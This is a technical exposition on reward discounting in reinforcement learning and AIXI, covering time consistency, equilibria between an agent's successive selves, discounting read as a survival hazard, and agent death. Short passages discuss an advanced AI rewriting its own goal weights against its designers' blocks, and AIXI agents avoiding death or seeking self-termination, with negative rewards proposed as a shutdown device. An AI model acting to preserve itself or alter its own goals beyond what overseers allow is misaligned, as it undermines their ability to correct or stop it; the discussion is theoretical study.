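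The argument about time scales is stronger, and one version of it holds exactly for power discounting. If a designer measures time in minutes instead of seconds, every date is divided by 60. This multiplies all the weights 1/k^(1 + ε) by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Geometric discounting lacks this property, since factors of 0.99 per second and 0.99 per minute describe very different agents.

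Power discounting is sensitive to the starting date instead. At step 1, a quadratic agent gives half of its weight to the first reward. It would rather have a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards than nothing now and 0.9 at every later step. Such an agent could do itself permanent damage before its horizon had time to grow. The designer can address this by starting the clock later, say at 1,001 instead of 1. The horizon is then 1,001 steps at the outset and grows to only 1,100 over the next 99 steps. However, this requires the designer to choose a time scale of about 1,000 steps, which is the kind of choice that quadratic discounting was supposed to make unnecessary.

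The case for a growing horizon does not settle the shape of the discount function or how fast the horizon should grow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, states that "Every damping introduces a time scale" and acknowledges that the multiple of age used as a horizon would need justification. An agent that plans for three times its age is as well defined as one that plans for its age. Faster growth is not automatically better. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, argue that agents should be allowed a growing horizon, but they also prove that quadratic discounting rules out a learning guarantee that is possible with a constant discount factor.

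*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours a different function, the universal discount, which weights the reward at step k by 2 to the power −K(k), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. The argument for this choice is that it excludes very little, because an environment can imitate a steeper discount by giving smaller rewards at later steps. But no program can compute the weights exactly, and they do not fall steadily. 10¹⁰⁰ has a much shorter description than most numbers of similar size, so a reward at that step would count for far more than the same reward at most of the steps just before it.

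## Time consistency: which discount functions keep an agent to its plan

The planning horizon of an agent with quadratic weights grows as the agent ages, but the agent always keeps to its plan because the weight of each reward depends only on the date the reward arrives. Many other discount functions weight a reward by its delay from the present, so its weight changes as its date approaches. The agent may then abandon a plan it considered optimal the day before, even though it has learned nothing new.

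### The discount matrix

Lattimore and Hutter cover both cases with a discount matrix. Its entry d(k, t) is the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. At step k, the agent values a policy at

d(k, k)·E[rₖ] + d(k, k + 1)·E[rₖ₊₁] + d(k, k + 2)·E[rₖ₊₂] + …

If weights belong to dates, as in quadratic discounting, d(k, t) is the same at every age k. Under sliding discounting, d(k, t) depends only on the delay t − k, so the agent applies the same list of weights afresh at each step. Samuelson's discounted utility model has this form. So do hyperbolic weights, which many researchers use to describe human choice and which can also arise from an unknown risk that the interaction ends:

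d(k, t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k))

The number κ controls how quickly the weights fall. Suppose κ is 1 per day, and a person can have $100 on one day or $110 the next.

| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 1 | 50 | 36.67 | $100 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | $100 |

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes, they take the $100. Thirty days ahead, the $110 is worth more than the $100 for every κ. On the day itself, it is worth 110/(1 + κ), so the same reversal happens exactly when κ exceeds 0.1. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments from 1994 in which many people made this pair of choices.

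A geometric agent cannot reverse its preference in this way, because one more day of delay multiplies the value by γ however far off the payments are. It always prefers the $110 if γ is above about 0.909, and the $100 if γ is lower. A quadratic agent would choose the $100 if the payments fell on steps 10 and 11, and the $110 if they fell on steps 40 and 41. But it holds each preference from step 1 until the money arrives, so it never breaks a plan.

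### An agent that always postpones

Lattimore and Hutter use a form of the waiting problem to show how much an inconsistent agent can lose. The reward for collecting is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent weights the current step and the next one by 1 and ignores all later steps.

At step 1 the agent compares collecting 1/2 now with collecting 2/3 at step 2, and waits. At step 2 its two-step window has moved to include step 3, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The same happens at every step, so the agent never collects and its total reward is zero, even though every plan it makes ends with collecting at the next step.

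An agent that always weights the next 100 steps equally plans to collect at the last step in its window. That step moves forward as time passes, so the agent never collects, and a longer window does not fix this. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps also weights 100 steps equally at the start, but its window ends at a fixed step, so it collects at step 100 as planned. An agent with geometric discounting also collects at the step it planned.

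Many programs for two-player games search to a fixed depth, so they have a moving window of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems in such games, presumably because few strategic games reward postponement in this way.

### The characterization theorem

A discount matrix is time-consistent if, in every environment, a policy that is optimal under the weights used at one age is also optimal under the weights used at every other age. The definition covers every environment because even a hyperbolic agent will never break a plan if it never has to trade an earlier reward against a later one.

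Lattimore and Hutter prove that a matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ·d(1, t) for every date t from k onward.

One direction is immediate, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

For the other direction, assume that the matrix is consistent and take any two dates t and u, both at step k or later. Consider an environment with a single choice, made at step k, between a reward of x at date t and a reward of y at date u. Set x = d(1, u) and y = d(1, t). By the weights of age 1, both options are then worth d(1, t)·d(1, u), so both are optimal. Consistency requires both to be optimal at age k as well, which means

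d(k, t)·d(1, u) = d(k, u)·d(1, t)

Dividing both sides by d(1, t)·d(1, u) gives

d(k, t)/d(1, t) = d(k, u)/d(1, u)

This holds for every pair of dates, so the ratio of new weight to old weight is the same number, αₖ, at every date. If an original weight d(1, t) is zero, the equation before the division shows that d(k, t) is zero too, so the rule still holds. The ratio αₖ cannot be zero, because the agent at step k would then be indifferent between all policies, while the agent at step 1 was not.

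The weights in the hyperbolic example are inconsistent by this test. At step 1, the weights for steps 31 and 32 are 1/31 and 1/32. At step 31, they are 1 and 1/2, so the first has grown by a factor of 31 and the second by a factor of 16. Under geometric discounting, both would have grown by the same factor, γ⁻³⁰.

### Strotz's result

According to Lattimore and Hutter, the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent form of sliding discounting. Strotz worked in continuous time without randomness. In discrete time, the result follows from the theorem in a few lines.

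Let f(n) be the weight that a sliding discount function gives to a delay of n steps. A reward at date t has a delay of t − 1 when the agent is at step 1 and t − 2 when it is at step 2. If the weights are consistent, there is a positive number α such that f(t − 2) = α·f(t − 1) for every t from 2 onward. Therefore

f(0) = α·f(1), f(1) = α·f(2), f(2) = α·f(3), …

Each weight is the previous one divided by α, so f(n) = f(0)·γⁿ with γ = 1/α. This is geometric discounting. The derivation also allows γ = 1, in which case the agent does not discount.

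### Why papers disagree about power discounting

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* describes geometric discounting as the only time-consistent kind. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, state this as a proposition and cite Lattimore and Hutter for a proof. But Lattimore and Hutter list power discounting, with weights such as 1/t², as time-consistent.

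The conflict arises because Skalse and Abate define a discount function as a function of delay, which the agent restarts at every step. Their definition of consistency requires that an agent's preference between two streams of reward stay the same if both start n steps later. The quadratic agent fails this requirement, since it prefers $100 at step 10 to $110 at step 11 but has the opposite preference at steps 40 and 41. An agent that fails the requirement breaks its plans if it restarts its weights, but the quadratic agent keeps to its plans because it does not restart them.

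| Rule | Weight at step k for a reward at step t | Keeps to its plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 if t − k is less than H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | Yes |
| Geometric with a factor that changes with age | gₖ^(t − k) | No |

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* gives an example for the last row. At step 0, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers a reward of 110 at step 4 to one of 100 at step 3. At step 1, its factor drops to 0.75, so it prefers the reward of 100.

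Whether an agent is consistent depends on whether it restarts its discount weights as well as on the shape of the curve. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on cause reversals if the agent restarts them each day, but not if it starts them once and keeps counting. Geometric weights are special because restarting them makes no difference, so an agent that uses them can keep to its plans without knowing the date.

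### How much a small inconsistency costs

Computers round numbers, so even a geometric agent will have slightly inconsistent weights. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem bounds the effect of this inconsistency. Let D(j, k), the distance between the weights at ages j and k, be the sum of |d(j, t) − d(k, t)| over all dates t that are still to come at both ages. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one set of weights with the other changes the value of the remaining rewards by at most D(j, k).

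Now compare the best plan at step 1 with what an agent gets by replanning at every step, and measure both by the weights of step 1. The theorem states that the agent loses at most

ε + D(1, n) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(n − 1, n)

Here n is the first step at which the original plan's remaining expected value is at most ε. The loss is small if the weights barely change from one step to the next and the sum of these changes before step n is small.

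The theorem also covers an agent that uses consistent weights but looks only H steps ahead. With a constant factor γ, the bound is at most 2γᴴ times the highest possible total value. For γ = 0.99, that is 2% when H = 460 and 73% when H = 100. For the agent with the two-step window, each new set of weights differs from the last by 1, which is more than the total reward at stake, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

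Small changes in the discount weights can still ruin a plan if there are enough of them. To show that their bound is nearly tight, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the current reward and gives a small equal weight to every later step up to some final date. It can start a permanent stream of rewards at any time, and the stream is very slightly better the later it starts. Because the current step has no weight, the agent expects to lose nothing by waiting one more step. If there are about 100 steps with a weight of 0.01 each, the original plan has a value of about 1. The agent postpones until the end and gets about 0.01, although its weights changed by only 0.01 at each step.

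### Three ways to act on inconsistent weights

When an agent's weights are inconsistent, "the optimal policy" depends on which age's weights one uses. Skalse and Abate use an example to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. An agent with hyperbolic weights (κ = 1) can buy a gym membership, which gives a reward of −1, or go home for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, which gives −16 followed by a reward of 30, or go home for 0.

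At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so this is the best plan. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Value by the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the original plan | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Plays an equilibrium against its later selves | Goes home at once | 0 |
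| Replans naively | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |

A naive agent makes the best plan by its present weights, takes the first step, and plans again. It ignores the possibility that it will later prefer a different plan. The two-step agent in the waiting problem behaves this way, as does an ordinary planning program given sliding weights that are not geometric.

The three behaviours coincide under geometric discounting. They matter for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an agent's rewards from its actions. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of an agent that discounts non-geometrically can reveal too little about its rewards to determine which policy would be optimal under geometric discounting.

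#### Committing in advance

An agent that foresees its own change of mind may try to prevent it. Lattimore and Hutter describe a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening. In the gym example, the agent would give up any reward below 1 at the start for a device that forced it to exercise later, since the original plan is worth 1 and the best alternative is worth 0.

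Software may have a simpler option. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an advanced AI with hyperbolic weights could rewrite them to include the time since the rewrite, so that each weight depends on the date of the reward instead of the delay until it. In their example, an agent with κ = 1 can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. If it rewrites its weights on Monday, it still compares 8 with 10 on Tuesday, and it waits.

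Miller and Yampolskiy also list reasons an agent might not do this. Its designers may have blocked such changes, the agent may dislike altering its own goals, or it may have more urgent things to do. It might instead restrict what its future self can do, even by reducing that self's intelligence or information, though Miller and Yampolskiy note that this could lead to worse decisions.

Commitment has drawbacks. The agent has to keep track of time, as a quadratic agent does. Skalse and Abate show that in some environments no policy based on the current state alone can carry out the original plan. A committed agent also keeps following the weights it had when it made the plan, even after its weights change. At the gym, it does something that it would reject by its current weights, and it might have made a different plan if it had committed a day earlier or later.

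#### Playing an equilibrium

If the agent cannot commit to a plan, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each self chooses one action and judges the outcome by its own weights. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the current self cannot gain by changing its own action while all later selves follow the policy. If the problem has a last step, the agent can find such a policy by working backwards. The self at the gym will go home, so the self at the start goes home at once, worth 0, instead of buying a useless membership, worth −1.

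The backward calculation cannot start when there is no last step. Lattimore and Hutter still prove that an equilibrium exists for every summable discount matrix, under the same conditions on actions, observations and rewards that guarantee an optimal policy. For each n, they change the environment so that it gives no reward after step n, then work backwards to find an equilibrium πₙ. As in the proof that an optimal policy exists, some subsequence of these policies converges to a policy π.

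Suppose some self could gain by departing from π. Value is continuous, so for large enough n, that self could also gain by making the same change to πₙ in the shortened problem. This is impossible because πₙ is an equilibrium there, so π is an equilibrium of the original problem.

Following an equilibrium solves the problem for the agent with the two-step window. In one equilibrium, it collects at odd steps and waits at even ones. At an even step, the agent knows that its next self will collect a larger reward, so it waits. At an odd step, it knows that its next self will wait and that any later reward falls outside its window, so it collects. The agent therefore gets 1/2 at step 1. But collecting at even steps and waiting at odd ones is also an equilibrium, and it gives the agent 2/3 at step 2. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the selves will settle on, although the self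 at step 1 moves first and would prefer the one that gives 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the economists Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard model of economic growth in which people use quasi-geometric discounting. This is geometric discounting with an extra penalty on everything after the present.

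Equilibria can also be hard to compute. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose discount factor changes with age and approaches a limit. It proves that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a particular action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With a constant factor, computing an optimal policy takes only polynomial time. Under a mild condition on the limiting factor, the paper also shows how to construct an equilibrium in which all selves after some date use the same rule.

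Lattimore and Hutter let policies depend on the whole history. Much of the later work looks for equilibria among simpler policies, where a deterministic equilibrium may not exist. Cao and Wang (2026) note in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that this can happen even with finitely many states.

When policies depend only on the current state, an agent may have no deterministic equilibrium. Suppose an agent with a two-step window, which counts rewards only from the current step and the next, can collect 1 once, at any time, and gets 0.1 for each step it waits. If the rule is "always collect", the current self does better by waiting, since it gets 0.1 now and 1 at the next step, for a total of 1.1. If the rule is "always wait", the current self expects only 0.2 and does better by collecting. Neither rule is therefore an equilibrium, but collecting with probability 8/9 at each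 step is one, because waiting is then worth 1, the same as collecting. Alternating between the two actions also works, but requires the agent to keep track of the time step.

Cao and Wang prove that a randomized equilibrium exists in a broad class of problems with infinitely many states and possibly unbounded rewards. They add a small bonus for choosing actions at random, find an equilibrium with the bonus, and then shrink the bonus to zero. They also study policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best response to it. It converges quickly if discounting is strong enough, but in a two-state example with weak discounting it alternates between two policies forever. Research on agents that must learn such equilibria from experience is at an early stage. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes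 progress in continuous-time problems as very limited.

### Procrastination in a simulation

Lamont and colleagues also looked for inconsistent behaviour in their 2017 simulation, which ran in the browser-based simulator AIXIjs. The agent could take a reward of 4 at once or 1,000 after six steps. For hyperbolic and geometric discounting, it planned ten steps ahead and sampled 10,000 possible futures. After each step, the researchers compared its action with the one it had planned a step earlier.

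The experiment used hyperbolic weights with eleven values of κ from 1 to 3. Below 1.8, the agent always pursued the large reward. At 1.8 and above, it took the small reward every time. At exactly 1.8, its plan at every step was to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one. It never started, so all 200 of its actions broke the previous plan. No other value of κ produced any inconsistent actions.

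With geometric discounting, Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions for any discount factor γ from 0.1 to 1. The agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and pursued the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because the options were close in value and the sampling was imprecise.

The agent in the experiment procrastinated with hyperbolic weights, but the published formula does not explain why it did so at κ = 1.8. With these weights, setting off at once for the large reward is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while taking one small reward first is worth about 89, so an exact planner would have set off immediately. The approximate planner, or some detail of the program, must have contributed to the delay, so the threshold of 1.8 is weak evidence about hyperbolic discounting in general.

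### Learning with general discounting and risk

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, built learning agents that commit to the weights they had at the start. Their method allows any discount function that never increases and different attitudes to risk. It uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the probability distribution of its future reward instead of just the average.

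An agent that cares about risk needs to know how much it has already earned, since a gamble may be acceptable with a large reserve and reckless without one. Moghimi and colleagues therefore add two things to the state: the time step and a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock. If dₜ is the original weight of step t, Cₜ the stock and Gₜ the future reward, both measured in units of step t, then

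total reward as valued at the start = dₜ·(Cₜ + Gₜ)

The agent can therefore judge its present options by their effect on the original objective. In a problem with a known last step, it can find an optimal policy by working backwards from that step.

In a small grid world where an agent chose among six targets with different delays and payoffs, changing the discount function had opposite effects depending on the agent's attitude to risk. When the agent cared only about its average return, switching from geometric discounting (γ = 0.8) to hyperbolic discounting (κ = 1) made it choose a nearer target. When it was strongly averse to risk, the same switch made it give up a guaranteed payoff of 20 for a more distant target that paid 30 or 40. With these parameters, hyperbolic discounting reduces the value of payoffs more than geometric discounting does at short delays and less at long ones.

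Moghimi and colleagues also simulated an investor who could pay for one goal halfway through a 30-period plan and for another, twice as valuable, at the end. A risk-neutral investor achieved the early goal in 43.8% of runs with hyperbolic weights (κ = 0.05) and in 27.5% with geometric discounting (γ = 0.99). The investor follows the original weights throughout, so no preference reverses during a run, although Moghimi and colleagues present the result as a preference reversal that geometric discounting cannot capture. Because there are rewards at only two dates, a geometric factor of about 0.976 would give the two goals the same relative weight as the hyperbolic function.

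Moghimi and colleagues ran their largest test on 50 Atari video games with risk-neutral agents. A weighted mixture of geometric discount functions approximates a hyperbolic one, so each agent learned values for ten discount factors and combined them. In an earlier method, Fedus and colleagues (2019) keep the proportions of the mixture fixed, which amounts to restarting the hyperbolic weights at every step. Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply the share of each factor γ by γᵗ at step t, so that the mixture continues to follow the original weights. If an agent starts with equal shares for factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the higher factor has 95% of the weight after five steps.

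They trained each agent for 10 million steps with κ = 0.05, three times per game, and compared average returns.

| Comparison agent | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed mixture, with the time step as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Same ten factors, but acts on the highest alone | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Single factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

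The consistent agent's average advantage over the fixed mixture was 39.9%, but this fell to 15.7% when the comparison agent also received the time step. Some of the gain therefore came from knowing the time. The rest may not come from consistency alone, because the consistent agent relies increasingly on its highest discount factors as a game goes on and so also plans further ahead than an agent with a fixed mixture. The two geometric agents in the last rows did not receive the time step, so it is unclear how much of their disadvantage came from the way they discounted.

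## Discounting as the chance that the interaction ends

Time consistency is one reason for an agent to fix its discount weights once instead of restarting them at every step. If each weight is the probability that the agent will still be running when a reward arrives, the agent has a second reason, because probability theory then determines how the weights should change as the agent survives.

### One sum, two readings

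Suppose an agent does not discount at all, but after each step the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the interaction continues t − 1 times in a row, which has probability γ^(t − 1). Otherwise it gets nothing at that step. If E[rₜ] is the expected reward at step t when the interaction lasts that long, the expected total is

E[r₁] + γ·E[r₂] + γ²·E[r₃] + …

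If the interaction continues after each round with probability γ, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted value of an endless interaction. In the guessing game with γ = 0.95, the player can expect 20 rounds at half a dollar each, or $10 in total, which is also the discounted value of always guessing 1 in an endless game.

The two readings also share a Bellman equation. The term γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′) can mean that the agent discounts the value of the next state by γ, or that each transition probability is multiplied by γ and the remaining probability, 1 − γ, leads to an end state with value zero.

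The equivalence requires a constant risk. If the chance of ending after step k is hₖ, the weight of step t is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁), which is geometric only if hₖ is constant. Other discount functions that never increase correspond to risks that change over time. Quadratic weights correspond to a chance of ending of 2/(k + 2) after step k, which is 67% at step 1, 17% at step 10 and 0.2% at step 1,000. A fixed lifetime of m steps corresponds to no risk of ending before step m and a certain end after it.

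For a single γ to represent the risk, the agent must also be unable to change it. In the engine problem with γ = 0.6, keeping a high-mileage engine is worth 0.5 and replacing it about 0.49, so the manager keeps it. Now suppose the 40% chance of losing the bus rises to 60% after any period in which the manager keeps a high-mileage engine, so that no single γ describes the problem. Keeping the engine is then worth 0.33, while replacing it whenever mileage is high is worth 0.48.

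Finally, the reward after the end must be zero, and the agent must care only about the average total. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, the discounted total is always 20. If the interaction instead has a 5% chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted total also averages 20, but one time in twenty it is 1.

### An unknown constant risk

The agent may know that the risk is constant without knowing how large it is. A hazard rate λ describes this risk, where γ = e^(−λ), so the probability of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on Peter Sozou's 1998 result that uncertainty about λ can produce hyperbolic weights.

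Suppose the agent's prior for λ is an exponential distribution with mean κ, whose density is (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ). The expected probability of surviving t steps is the average of e^(−λt) under this prior:

S(t) = ∫ (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/κ)) dλ = (1/κ)/(t + 1/κ) = 1/(1 + κt)

With a known hazard rate of 0.05 per step, the chance that the interaction lasts at least 100 steps is 0.7%. If the rate is unknown but has a mean of 0.05, the chance rises to 17%, because the rate may well be much lower than 0.05, and most long interactions come from those cases.

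These weights have an infinite sum, so a steady reward again has infinite value. For any positive λ, the interaction is certain to end, after about 1/λ steps on average. But the prior puts enough probability on rates near zero that the average of 1/λ is infinite.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* uses a gamma distribution for the prior, with parameters α and β and mean α/β. Expected survival is then 1/(1 + t/β)^α, and the exponential prior is the case α = 1. Bounded rewards always have a finite value when α is above 1. When α is at or below 1, a reward that always stays above some positive level has infinite value. With α = 2, the effective horizon after t steps is β + t, so it grows with age, much as it does under quadratic discounting. The designer still has to choose the prior, but this growth has a justification that quadratic discounting lacked, since long survival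 is evidence that the risk is low.

### What survival teaches the agent

An agent that has survived s steps has learned something about λ. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior density by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long at each rate. The result is again an exponential distribution, now with mean κ/(1 + κs). The expected probability of surviving another n steps is therefore

1/(1 + κn/(1 + κs)) = (1 + κs)/(1 + κ(s + n)) = S(s + n)/S(s)

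Each future date's new weight is its original weight divided by S(s). All the weights therefore grow by the same factor, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

In the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, with κ = 1 per day, both the person who updates and the person who restarts the curve initially prefer the $110. By day 30, the first person's expected hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 1/31 per day, so $110 tomorrow is worth 110 × 31/32, or about $107, and they wait. The second person applies the original curve again and takes the $100. Restarting the curve would make sense only if the 30 days had provided no evidence about the risk.

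Fedus and colleagues attribute the same pattern of choices to the risk that a stranger who promises money will not pay. If people don't know how large that risk is, it can explain both choices when they make them today, but not why someone would plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on the day, after the stranger had kept the promise open until then.

A hazard rate that changes at every step does not justify restarting the discount curve. If the rate were redrawn from the same prior before each step, the chance of surviving any step would be 1/(1 + κ), independently of the others, and the weights would be geometric. Restarting is justified only for an agent that believes, at every step, that the rate has just changed and will now stay fixed.

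The consistent Atari agents of Moghimi and colleagues perform an equivalent update. They multiply the share of each discount factor γ by γᵗ, which is Bayes' rule for an agent that has survived t steps and treats each factor as a possible survival rate.

### Training agents for an uncertain ending

Fedus and colleagues used the link between hazard and discounting to train agents with a fixed mixture of discount factors. Moghimi and colleagues later compared their own agents with this fixed mixture. For κ = 1, an exact mixture would give every factor between 0 and 1 equal weight, because the integral of γᵗ over that range is 1/(1 + t).

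They first tested this in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. The agent trained without risk, using hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.05. The test had no discounting, but they drew an unknown hazard rate for each episode from the matching exponential prior. The true value of path i is then i/(1 + 0.05i²), and paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22.

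The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single discount factor. The advantage depended on a good prior. When the agent assumed half the true κ, its error was 0.814, worse than that of the best single factor. When hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. An agent with γ = 0.975 also chooses a best path in the original test, although it misestimates the paths' values. Because Pathworld involves only one decision, it cannot distinguish an agent that updates its weights from one that restarts them.

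Adding the hyperbolic method to Rainbow, a strong standard algorithm, improved scores in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained an agent that learned the same set of values but acted on a single discount factor, and it did nearly as well. They concluded that most of the gain came from learning about several horizons at once, which helps the network represent the game. They also noted that real hazards may vary with time and with the agent's policy, which their model excludes.

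*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) built the update into the agent. The agent works in continuous time with a known model of the environment, and at time t it weights a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t). In one simulation, the agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest later. It spent at first, then switched to investing as the expected risk of ending fell. In another, the agent moved along a line to a small nearby reward, stayed there for a while, then left for a larger, more distant one. With exponential discounting, neither policy changed over time.

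The paper calls these switches preference reversals, but the agent never departs from its plan. It expects from the start to invest later if it survives, and then does so.

More recent work drops the link to risk. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) use a small network to set the weight of each of ten discount factors in each state. The agent faced three grid-world tasks in sequence, each with a maximum return of about 40, and scored between 36 and 40 throughout, but in the third task the network gave more weight to poorly performing factors in five of the runs. The best single factors corresponded to horizons of 16 to 32 steps in the first task and 128 in the third, although episodes could run for thousands of steps and never ended at random. A discount factor that helps an agent learn can therefore be far from the agent's chance of survival.

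### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the ranking of policies if the interaction cannot end, because the value of every policy changes by c times the sum of the discount weights. The ranking also stays the same if the interaction can end but the agent cannot affect the risk of ending. If the agent's actions do affect that risk, a policy that prolongs the interaction receives the constant more often, and the ranking can change.

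*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a simple "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights add up to 1.

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, because the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^(−t), which makes the value the sum of 2 · 2^(−t) · 2^(−t). The table shows the effect of adding the same number to both rewards.

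| Added to both rewards | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 | Value of always choosing 2 if nothing could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 and 12 | 11 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| −2 | −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.8 makes the risky action better, even though both rewards are still positive. The choice reverses whenever the designer subtracts more than 0.5. Without the risk of ending, action 2 would be better by 1 in every row. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which action is better, because the reward after the end stays zero.

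### Missing probability in AIXI

AIXI allows for the possibility that the interaction ends, even though nobody programs an ending into it. Its mixture includes environments whose programs may stop producing output, for example by entering an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the mixture has to include them.

As a result, the probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. A model with this property is a semimeasure. After some history, it might give probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, leaving 0.1 unassigned. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which the probabilities always add up to one.

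Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that this is equivalent to adding a death state, which the agent enters with the missing probability and can never leave, and where every reward is zero. The proof shows that the two expected totals differ only in the terms for the death state's rewards, which add nothing.

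The agent's behaviour depends on this reward of zero, even though the designer never chose it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids a certainly fatal action whenever some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable of doing so. They also warn that an agent trying to destroy itself would itself be dangerous.

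An agent that learns about its environment from experience never observes its own death. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10% risk of death per step. If it survives 10 steps, it assigns the safe one a probability of 74%, and if it survives 50, 99.5%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it takes tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the true risk.

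This result, which they call counterintuitive, follows from the same calculation as the falling hazard rate above. If half of a large group of agents really faced the 10% risk, the survivors' beliefs would be accurate on average. An agent that faces the risk and survives 50 steps is badly mistaken, but only about one in 200 survives that long. The result does not extend to actions the agent avoids. An agent that never steps off a cliff can keep believing that the fall would kill it.

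AIXI therefore cannot rely on the missing probability to keep its total reward finite. As it lowers its estimate of the chance that the interaction will end, the resulting discounting fades, so the agent needs a separate discount function.

### Rewards earned before the end

When an interaction can end, there are two ways to extend the usual definition of value. They differ in what happens to rewards that the agent has already collected. Write E[x; k] for the expected value of x when x counts as zero unless the interaction reaches step k. Apart from rescaling, the two definitions are

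recursive value = γ₁·E[r₁; 1] + γ₂·E[r₂; 2] + γ₃·E[r₃; 3] + …

iterative value = the limit, as m grows, of E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … + γₘrₘ; m]

The recursive value counts every reward the agent receives, while the iterative value counts a reward only if the interaction continues forever afterward. The two values are equal if the interaction cannot end.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which maximizing iterative value and maximizing recursive value lead to very different rewards. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction. The other gives a tiny reward ε, followed by zeros forever. The first action has an iterative value of zero because no history continues after it, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses ε, while an agent that maximizes recursive value chooses the reward of 1.

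If the interaction has a constant risk of ending at each step, the chance of reaching step m tends to zero as m grows. Because the discounted rewards are bounded, every policy then has an iterative value of zero, so the iterative definition cannot rank them. Only the recursive definition is compatible with reading γ as a survival probability.

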